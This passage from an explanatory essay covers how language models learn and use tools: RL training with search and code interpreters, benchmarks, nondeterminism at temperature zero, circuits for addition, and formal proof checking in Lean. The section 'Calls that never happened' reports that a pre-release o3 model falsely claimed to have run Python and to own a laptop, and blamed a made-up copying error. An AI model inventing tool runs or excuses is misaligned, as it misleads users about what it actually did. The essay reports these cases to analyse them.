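Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t in the episode, and π is the probability that the model gives it. A_t is the advantage, which is positive if the episode went better than expected from that point and negative if it went worse. I(y_t) is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for retrieved ones (setting it to 0 is called masking), and N is the number of the model's own tokens.

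Suppose that the shop's model generates an 8-token query, receives a 300-token sales report and answers correctly in 6 tokens. With masking, training makes the 14 tokens that the model generated more likely. Without masking, training would mostly teach the model to generate the sales report, which the search tool already supplies. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents for the same reason, but it doesn't mask the evidence that the model writes down from them, because the model should learn to choose and word that evidence.

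The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over seven question sets. A score of 1 would mean that every answer matched exactly.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.181 |
| Model-directed search by prompting alone (Search-o1) | 0.206 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 |
| Fixed retrieval pipeline | 0.304 |
| Reinforcement learning with search, no masking | 0.343 |
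| Reinforcement learning with search and masking | 0.431 |

Model-directed search did worse than the fixed pipeline before training, much as Ferrazzi and colleagues found for repeated searching, but did much better after it. Some of the improvement comes from the training alone, since reinforcement learning without search also raised the score by almost 0.1. The advantage over the fixed pipeline held on the five question sets that Jin and colleagues did not use in training. It was smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose best version scored 0.336, against 0.270 for the fixed pipeline. The 7-billion-parameter model also searched more often as training went on. Training did not reward searching directly, but episodes with searches were presumably more likely to end in a correct answer.

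In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a Python interpreter, where the argument of each call is code the model writes. They first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on solutions that used code in place of manual calculations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. They gave no reward for code that runs, because a model can learn to collect such a reward without solving the problem. They excluded the interpreter's output from the training loss, but the model still received that output as input, including error messages.

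On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, the model scored 40.9% after the first stage and 67.0% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. A version that learned to reason in text alone took 1,080 steps to reach 40.0%. By the end of training, nearly 98% of responses contained code. Compared with the start, programs were almost five times as long and responses were about 40% shorter. No one had written a rule about when to use the interpreter. Accounts of agency address whether a pattern selected by a reward counts as pursuing a goal.

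Search-R1 and ReTool each had one tool with one argument. A single reward at the end may not be enough for harder tasks with several tools and many arguments, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which call went wrong. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that matching the final answer is too coarse a signal for such tasks and that training needs more detailed feedback.

### Calls that never happened

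A reward for the final answer also does not depend on how the model describes its work. A model can generate the sentence "I ran this in Python" when no Python program has run. A tool call has taken place only if the runtime has parsed and executed it.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found many such false claims when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes conversations in which the model had no tool for running code. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave one and claimed to have generated and tested it with Python. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT.

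Transluce offers several possible explanations but doesn't establish any of them. Training that rewards correct answers may encourage confident guesses. OpenAI's software also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context between turns, so when a user asked how it had found an answer, the model had no record of that reasoning and could only generate a plausible account. A model that often had an interpreter in training may also describe using one when it has none.

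The findings concern one model from 2025, so they don't show how often current models make such claims. Any model's claim can be checked against a log of every call the runtime executes. If no call appears in the log, no code ran. The model's own account is a poor substitute for the log, because questioning the model further only produces more text.

### Where calls go wrong

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes the best-known test of tool calling, which comes from the University of California, Berkeley. The test's software breaks each call into its parts and checks the function and arguments against the expected ones, which is much easier to do for thousands of functions than running each of them. The test also includes requests that the model should answer without making a call. Leading models did very well on single calls but had more trouble remembering information,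 adapting decisions to new circumstances and completing long tasks.

According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score in V4, the current version, and conversations over several turns make up 30%. Single calls to functions supplied by experts, single calls to functions supplied by users, and recognising that no tool is relevant each count for 10%. At the end of October 2026, the highest score among the 56 model variants on the site was 77.5%. That result had been listed since April, so it probably understates what the newest models can do.

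Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest overall, with roughly 89% on the expert-written single calls, 73.76% on memory and 68.38% on multi-turn conversations. Splunk is a software vendor, but its overall figure matches the one on LLM Reference.

The conversations come in four kinds. In the basic kind, the model has everything it needs. In the others, a necessary tool is missing at first, the user has left out a necessary detail, or the context is full of irrelevant material. Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4* lists results for several smaller models, including these three:

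| Model | Basic | Tool missing | Detail missing | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60 | 52 | 29 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 58.5 | 47.5 | 35 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 47 | 14 | 28 | 45.5 |

The benchmark reports success rates for these categories, so Wizwand's figures are most likely percentages of tasks completed, although column headings such as "Miss Parameter Rate" could also refer to errors. If the figures are success rates, a missing detail lowers all three models' scores far more than a long context does. The models probably make the mistake from the refund example, supplying an order number that the customer never gave. Checking the call against the schema won't catch this, because an invented number has the same form as a real one. The runtime would have to look the number up in the shop's records before issuing the refund, and it would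 still miss an invented number that happened to belong to another customer.

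## Deterministic, random, explicit and learned components

Engineers often leave checks like looking up an order number to ordinary code because they consider tools deterministic and models not. Hugging Face gives the example of a surfing website whose customers either search a knowledge base or fill in a contact form. If these two routes cover every request, it advises developers to code them, because a "deterministic workflow" without unpredictable language models will be "100% reliable". The advice is sensible, but it merges the distinction between deterministic and random components with the one between explicit and learned components.

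The first is between deterministic and random components. A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input and starting state, and a random one may not. The second is between explicit components, such as the program that splits documents in a RAG system, and learned components, such as the encoder. All four combinations exist:

| | Explicit | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A routine that sorts the shop's orders by date | A network with frozen weights, where software always takes the likeliest token |
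| Random | A Monte Carlo simulation of next month's sales | The same network, where software draws each token at random according to its probability |

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by repeatedly drawing random numbers. To estimate the chance that the shop will run out of umbrellas next month, a program could draw a random number of buyers for each day, subtract that number from the stock, and simulate the month 10,000 times. If the umbrellas run out in 1,240 of these simulations, the estimate is 12.4%. A second run might give 12.1% because the random draws differ, even though a programmer wrote every line of the code.

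Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the case of a network that samples. The model in a customer-support system gives a raw score, called a logit, to each possible next token. Software turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. In their example there are four possible tokens, each of which stands for a whole action:

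| Next action | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass the case to a human | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, the system passes about one in five customers to a human, even when they all send the same message. Temperature 0 would require dividing by zero, so software instead picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

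In a language model that samples, the learned part is, at least in principle, deterministic, and the random part is explicit. The network computes the logits by a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and they are the same at every temperature. A few lines of ordinary code then draw a token at random.

Even the draw is seldom strictly random. It normally uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, which is software that runs language models, includes an example that samples at temperature 0.7 with a seed of 42 and still gives reproducible text. The umbrella simulation would also repeat its 12.4% if the programmer fixed the seed.

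### Why models vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) involves no random draw, yet the output of commercial models still varies. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, warns that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested one of Alibaba's large Qwen3 models by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

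The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The result therefore depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines repeatedly shuffled and added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

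The order of addition in turn depends on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size rises and falls with demand. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that kernels, the routines that run on the graphics chips, divide up their sums according to the size of their input. A kernel may compute each sum in one piece when the batch is large, but may split it across several otherwise idle parts of the chip when the batch is small. The shop manager's question can therefore produce slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

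A language model server is deterministic if its input is taken to be the complete set of requests. Each user controls only one of those requests, so the server is not deterministic from the user's side. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that this nondeterminism comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, and points out that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time.

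Repeating the same computation does not always give the same result. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) repeated an identical computation on Nvidia's GH200 hardware and got exact matches at only 30% of positions. The paper traced the mismatches to one attention routine, and switching it off eliminated them. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. Which parts a token goes through can depend on the other requests in the batch.

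A tiny change in the logits alters the output only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices of a small Qwen model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Processing the texts alone a second time changed none of the choices. Batching changed 62, or 0.19%, and in every case the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. If these changes were independent, about 85% of 1,000-token texts would contain at least one, and every token after a changed one has a different context.

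Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that a change in server load changed a model's final answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. In a system with tools, the two tokens with nearly equal probabilities could be the names of different tools.

Nondeterminism caused by batching is easy to miss. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed more than half of the next-token choices in texts of 256 tokens and none in texts of 512. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

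Thinking Machines' remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Their own system, which keeps the fast kernels and fixes the values that determine which kernel runs, takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels for both training and running a large model, with little loss of speed.

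Another remedy is to store numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, which eliminated every changed token in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test but took about twice the memory and computation. They also trained a model to widen the gap between its two leading tokens. This reduced the share of texts that differed between batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered the model's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Variation at temperature zero occurs mostly because companies favor speed, and not because the network is learned.

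### What determinism does not guarantee

Hugging Face presumably uses "100% reliable" to mean that the system gives correct results, which determinism does not ensure. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 on every run, although the correct answer is 0.1. A script that opens the wrong month's sales file will likewise keep giving the shop the same wrong figure. Outputs can also vary without being wrong. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true, because Queens is part of New York City.

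A deterministic component can still be hard for a person to predict. A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, but even someone who has its code and seed can't name the thousandth number without doing the computation. Some random processes are much easier to predict in aggregate, such as a million coin tosses, about half of which will come up heads even though nobody knows how the next one will land.

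A third property is verifiability, which means that someone can establish that a component meets a written specification. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, wrote such a specification for determinism. If two requests have the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampling procedure, and run on the same model and set-up, their logits and tokens must be identical down to the last bit at every position that both outputs reach, whatever else the server is doing. They then built a program for running language models and proved that it meets this specification. One part of the proof covers how the program schedules requests and reuses earlier results, and the other covers the order of operations in the kernels. Both parts rest on assumptions, such as a correct compiler.

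Their work also shows how much less a test establishes than a proof. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 of their comparisons on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, it passed only 209 with one attention routine and 447 with another. (Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models, so vLLM had not claimed otherwise.)

Qin and colleagues point out that a system could meet their specification and still compute the wrong logits every time. A specification of the right answers is usually much harder to write. Suppose the shop uses a network with frozen weights to sort customers' emails into complaints and other messages. The network may be deterministic, but nobody can prove that it sorts correctly without a precise definition of a complaint.

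A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still be unstable, meaning that a slight change in the input can produce a very different output. With greedy decoding, a model might always respond to "Can I return these boots?" by looking up the order, but always respond to "Is it possible to return these boots?" by passing the case to a human. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes to the wording or structure of a task can make a language model's performance collapse. Explicit programs can be unstable too, sometimes by design. For example, a rule that gives free delivery from $50 treats orders of $49.99 and $50 differently.

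### Three hard cases

A web search can return different results for the same query on different days, even if the search program consists entirely of explicit code and uses no random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal treat the result of a tool call as a function of both the call and the current state of the environment, which here includes the index of web pages. The search is deterministic given the same query and index, but the model's call contains only the query, so a repeated call can bring a different result into the context. Fixing the model's random seed doesn't prevent this. To repeat a run exactly, a developer has to save the search results and supply them again.

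A tool can also be a neural network, as Wang and colleagues' definition of a tool allows. Hugging Face mentions an image generator among the things a model can call, and its surfing website could have a whole RAG system as a tool. The shop's email classifier could be another. The runtime would handle a call to it as it handles a call to the calculator, and the word "complaint" would arrive in the same format as the number 45,991. The format doesn't show that the number came from the rules of arithmetic and the word from fitted weights, so a developer who assumes that tools are explicit and only the language model is learned will check the wrong things.

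The third case is a classifier compiled into a lookup table. Suppose a network predicts high or low demand from the product type (one of 200) and the month. A developer can run it on all 2,400 combinations, store the answers and delete the network. The entries came from a learned component, but the table is an explicit program because its text determines its output for every input it accepts. The manager can read and correct every entry before anyone relies on it. However, the table contains no reasons for its entries, and it has no row for a new product type if the shop adds one.

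Such a table would be too large to build for a language model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind, now known as Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner explain that language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorise some of their training text, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that was not in it. Much of their input is also new, so something other than stored answers has to determine the output.

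### What settles the output for a new input

The most important distinction for explaining a component's behaviour is whether a written specification determines what it does on new inputs. Suppose the shop's code approves a refund if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks on day 31 for a refund on boots that arrived on day 29. Under the rule, the customer gets no refund, even if the programmer never thought of late deliveries. If the manager finds this unfair, a programmer can change the specific line of code responsible.

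Now suppose the shop has trained a network on 5,000 past staff decisions. The network will also produce a verdict on the boots, but no document states what that verdict will be, so the manager can only find out by running the network. The verdict depends on how the weights generalise from past cases, perhaps none of which involved a late delivery. The network might well make the fairer decision.

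A network is a written text too, in that its weights and the code that multiplies them fix the output for every input, provided that the order of addition stays the same. But those weights may be billions of numbers, and nobody wrote any of them to state a condition about refunds or delivery dates. Researchers can sometimes work out such conditions afterwards. Millière and Buckner describe studies that found circuits, parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, that make verbs agree with their subjects, which is a far narrower task than deciding a shop's refunds. If someone found a complete circuit for refunds and confirmed that nothing else affected the decision, the network would be much more like the coded rule.

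Whatever determinism implies about agency, developers can often add or remove determinism by changing the temperature setting, seed or kernel, but none of these changes gives a learned component a specification. The umbrella simulation is random, but its code fixes how often each result will occur. The programmer can therefore work out in advance that about 95% of runs with 10,000 repetitions will come within 0.7 percentage points of the figure that the assumptions imply. A language model with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels would give the same verdict on the boots every time, but the manager would still be unable to work out that verdict beforehand.

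## What explicit programs and learned models each contribute

People can disagree about whether a refund was right, which makes it hard to compare the shop's coded rule with a network. An addition problem has one correct answer, and both an explicit program and a language model can add.

### Two ways of adding

Column addition works from right to left. To add 36 and 59, a program adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. The rule is the same for every column, so a program that adds two-digit numbers can also add two-hundred-digit ones. The longer sum requires a hundred times as many steps and more memory, but no new instructions.

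A language model can produce 95 without a calculator, but it uses a different method. Researchers traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, by looking for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that respond to a particular property of the text. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum and ends in a feature for "near 92". The other handles only the last digits. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, in effect one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, and it gives a last digit of 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, only 95 matches both results.

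When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, not the computation they had traced. The model presumably learned to describe that method from its training text.

An estimate and a last digit are not enough to add longer numbers. Suppose a network estimated a six-digit sum at 900,000, give or take 1%. About 1,800 numbers in that range end in 5, so other pathways would have to supply the middle digits. They would also have to handle carries across many columns, as in 999,999 + 1, where the last column changes all the others. A network with the two-digit mechanism may or may not learn such pathways in training.

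A network can learn to add longer numbers accurately. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network to add six-digit numbers, then worked out which algorithms its weights implemented. They copied those weights into a larger network and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network was accurate and reused the copied parts for both operations. Researchers could therefore inspect its addition almost as easily as a written program. However, the original network was trained on six-digit numbers, while column addition works for numbers of any length.

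The network in Claude can also recognize when addition is needed and supply a missing number, while a program for column addition has to be given both numbers and told to add them. In one test, the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation didn't include 1959 or indicate that a sum was needed, so other parts of the network had to select addition and supply 1959 first. The feature for 6 and 9 was active here too, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

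### What a network can compute in one pass

Better training cannot remove some of a network's limits. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens in the context in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds computation to each layer but doesn't add layers, so a single pass has only a fixed number of stages in which one result can build on another.

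Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) turned this into a theorem about the model alone in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that circuits of constant depth, whose size grows polynomially with the input's length, can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) The problems they can solve form the class TC⁰.

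Suppose a shop has five products on five shelves, and the staff keep swapping products two at a time. A manager gives the model a list of all the swaps and asks which product is now on which shelf. Most theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can solve this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any given transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on some long list, however much it is trained.

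A circuit can work out all the carries in an addition at once, so addition is not such a problem. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model gets a long sum wrong. More likely, training hasn't produced the right weights.

Intermediate steps loosen the limit, because each pass can build on the tokens from earlier ones. If the model writes out the arrangement of the shelves after every swap, each new line requires working out only one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This requires only the basic loop that generates text, with no tool. But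 the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, and it assumes the context has room for every step.

Real contexts have a maximum length. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a context of c tokens, a model has about V^c possible inputs. This number is enormous but finite, so some problems, such as comparing two lists of unlimited length, will be too large for any such system. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this limit by adding a memory outside the model. A simple program stored pieces of the model's output and put them into later prompts. Without any change to its weights, Google's Flan-U-PaLM could then simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract device that can carry out any algorithm if the right data are in its memory.

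Schuurmans' result applies to the whole system, and it requires unlimited memory and the correct output at every step. It depends less on the language model than the title suggests, because the universality comes from the memory and the loop. The Turing machine has 15 states and two symbols, so its complete table of rules has only 30 entries. A programmer could replace the model with that table, and the system would still be universal.

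### What tools add in theory

Tools also provide storage. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that the number of a model's parameters limits how many facts it can hold in its weights. A counting argument shows why. A network with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. If there are N unrelated facts and each can take V values, there are V^N possible sets of facts. To be able to store any of these sets, the network needs at least as many settings as there are sets, so

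N ≤ bP / log₂ V

A model with a billion 16-bit weights could hold at most 1.6 billion facts if each fact specifies one of 1,024 values. In practice it would hold far fewer, because the same weights also have to encode grammar and everything else the model learns. With a database as a tool, the model only has to learn how to form a query and copy the result. Houliston and colleagues proved that it can then recall an unlimited number of facts.

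The bound applies to the model alone. Unlimited recall requires the model and database together, and assumes that the database is correct. The bound also assumes that the facts are unrelated. If every price in the shop were the cost plus 40%, the model could learn that one rule instead of storing each price separately.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares a model that has a code interpreter with one that can only generate text, when both have a limited number of tokens. Suppose the shop manager wants to know how many of a million past orders included both boots and an umbrella. A program that counts them might take 60 tokens. Going through the orders in text would take at least one token each, so a model with a budget of 200,000 tokens could do the count only with the interpreter.

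Lin and Xu also prove the stronger claim that a model with a tool can produce solutions that the text-only model would practically never generate. Their proof relies on a random oracle, an idealised function whose values nobody can work out without querying it. If a value has 100 bits, a model without access has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of guessing it. By contrast, anyone with enough time and paper could work through an ordinary Python program by hand. For most practical tasks, then, the interpreter's advantage lies in length, speed and reliability.

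### Experiments with an interpreter

In practice, the size of this advantage depends on the model and the task. In an early experiment that separated the two contributions, *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex model a few maths problems with solutions written as Python programs. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, an interpreter ran it, and the program's output counted as the answer.

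On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model solved 72% by writing programs and about 66% by reasoning in text. The researchers then replaced numbers in the problems with much larger ones, without changing the wording. The model now solved less than a quarter of the problems by reasoning in text, but still solved about 61% with programs. The problems required the same steps as before, so most of the difference must have come from the calculations.

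The researchers also had Codex write the program and then generate its output without running it. Codex solved only about 23% of the original problems this way, so the gain came from executing the code, not from writing the solution as code. Programs that misrepresented the problem probably account for most of the 28% that PAL got wrong, since the interpreter could not repair them.

Codex is long out of date, and current models make far fewer arithmetic slips of this kind, but the arrangement is still in use. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as one in which the model breaks down the problem and a reliable runtime handles "execution and correctness". "Correctness" is an overstatement, because the runtime guarantees at most that the program runs as written, and the program can still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

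More recent work suggests that access to code can make this kind of mistake more common. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compares models with and without a code interpreter on 1,679 competition-level maths problems, chosen because Python would help but not be enough to solve them. The interpreter raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but in pairwise comparisons of the reasoning, models without tools won up to 41.5% more often. The more often a model called the interpreter, the less coherent its reasoning was, and errors shifted from arithmetic towards logic, unjustified assumptions and a lack of creativity. The paper calls this problem "tool-induced myopia", in which models use a program's result in place of an argument.

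A language model might use a program to check whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. If the program tests n = 0 to n = 39, it will find a prime every time, and the model might conclude that the formula always gives primes. For n = 40, however, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The model's mistake would be to generalize from 40 correct results to every whole number.

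The finding needs some caution because both large figures are the most extreme results, not averages. Part of the shift in errors is also inevitable, since removing arithmetic mistakes increases the share of every other kind. Models may also call the interpreter more often on harder problems, where their reasoning would have been worse anyway. But neither effect explains why models without tools won the direct comparisons. The problem seems correctable. *From Proof to Program* reports that further training models to treat tool results as evidence improved both their answers and their reasoning.

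The importance of weaker reasoning depends on what the user needs. A shop manager who wants last month's total doesn't need an elegant derivation, while in mathematics the argument is often the main result.

### Checking as a separate contribution

Explicit programs can also check a model's answers. In the programming language Lean, for example, people or models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so even a model that usually fails can produce reliable theorems, as long as someone discards the proofs that Lean rejects.

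OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of such a check. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts on 372 (about 9%) of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so Lean cannot have been the only test for publication.

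OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician cited by Infobae, expects most results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean version, which are the majority.

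A Lean version exposes an error in a paper only if it follows the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a simple example that it may not. The theorem states that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

The polynomial p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1) is never negative in that range, because neither factor is. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It produced a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, so the check established the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

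Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions can break down in finite time. At one point, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. At another point, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments.

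Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians who want to build on an intermediate result in the paper have to check that result separately.

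The formal statement needs checking too. If the Lean version of the small theorem covered only x ≥ 1, Lean would accept a valid proof, and a careless reader might think it covered x ≥ −1. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with "sorry" or add assumptions as new axioms, so a reader has to rule out both. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate every possible mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than problems that computers provably cannot solve. Their argument is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a careful mathematician confirming that one particular statement is right.

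### How errors multiply

The shop has no checker as strict as Lean for most of its tasks, and a small chance of error at each step can become a large one over a whole task. Suppose that every step requires one tool call, with these invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier stages went right:

| What has to go right | Depends mainly on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of tool | Model | 0.98 |
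| The arguments | Model | 0.95 |
| The execution | Tool | 1 |
| The reading of the result | Model | 0.99 |

The chance of completing one step is 0.98 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92. If a task takes ten independent steps, the chance of completing all ten is 0.92169¹⁰ ≈ 0.44, so the system fails at more than half of these tasks even though the tool never fails.

Exact execution still helps. If the model did the calculations itself and got 97% of them right, the ten-step figure would fall to 0.33. Once execution is perfect, further improvement has to come from elsewhere. Raising the probability of correct arguments from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise the figure to 0.67. Alternatively, a check that caught every failed step and let the system try again once, with the same chance of success, would raise it to 0.94.

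The assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful. If one confusing request causes errors in all ten steps, failures cluster in a few tasks, so more tasks succeed than the calculation suggests. Retrying then helps less, because the model is likely to repeat the error. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that systems trained on recorded behaviour can encounter situations unlike their training data, where errors compound, although further training on the system's own actions can reduce this. Error messages have the opposite effect when they lead the model to correct a bad call.

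The choice of tool may also depend on more than one learned component. When there are hundreds of tools, their descriptions don't all fit into the context. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a retriever first selects a short list. If the retriever leaves out the right tool, the model can't choose it.

A model that reasons better won't necessarily choose tools better. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) investigates tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't suit the task. Reinforcement learning made this more frequent, both on tasks with tools and on maths problems without them. The paper found the same association with other ways of producing reasoning, including in models whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off. Constrained decoding can prevent calls to tools that don't exist, but the model can still choose an available tool that doesn't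 suit the task.

### The division of labour

The model determines the explicit program's input and how its output is used, and the program computes the output from that input. Suppose the shop took $248,600 last month and later refunded $12,400 of it. "Last month's sales" could mean the amount before or after refunds. A calculator gives 18.5% of the first as $45,991 and 18.5% of the second as $43,697. Both results are exact, but the calculator can't determine which one the manager wanted.

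Developers can change which decisions the code makes and which the model makes, as with the refund tool that takes no arguments. If the accountant always means sales after refunds, developers can build that choice into a tool called "net_sales_last_month". This removes one source of error, but the tool can't answer a manager who asks about sales before refunds.

With a code interpreter, the model contributes more because it also writes the procedure, including which file to use, how to define a month and how to treat refunds. If the script mistakenly leaves out refunds, the interpreter will still run it as written.

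## Programs written by the model

When a model writes a script to total last month's sales, the script normally disappears once the interpreter has run it. The runtime could also save it for next month, and in some systems the model rewrites parts of the runtime itself. These practices differ in who checks the program and in what is left afterwards:

| Practice | Who writes it | Who tests it | What persists | What later runs gain |
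|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script run once | Model | Usually nobody, though a crash produces an error message | Its output and any files it changed | No new ability |
| A program that combines supplied tools | Model | Usually nobody, though the runtime can check each call | The effects of the calls | No new ability |
| A function saved for reuse | Model | Model, developers or both | The function and its description | They can call the function without writing it again |
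| A change to the runtime's code | Model | Usually a benchmark that developers chose | A new version of the runtime | They have different tools, instructions or steps |

The PAL experiments used scripts run once.

### Tool calls written as code

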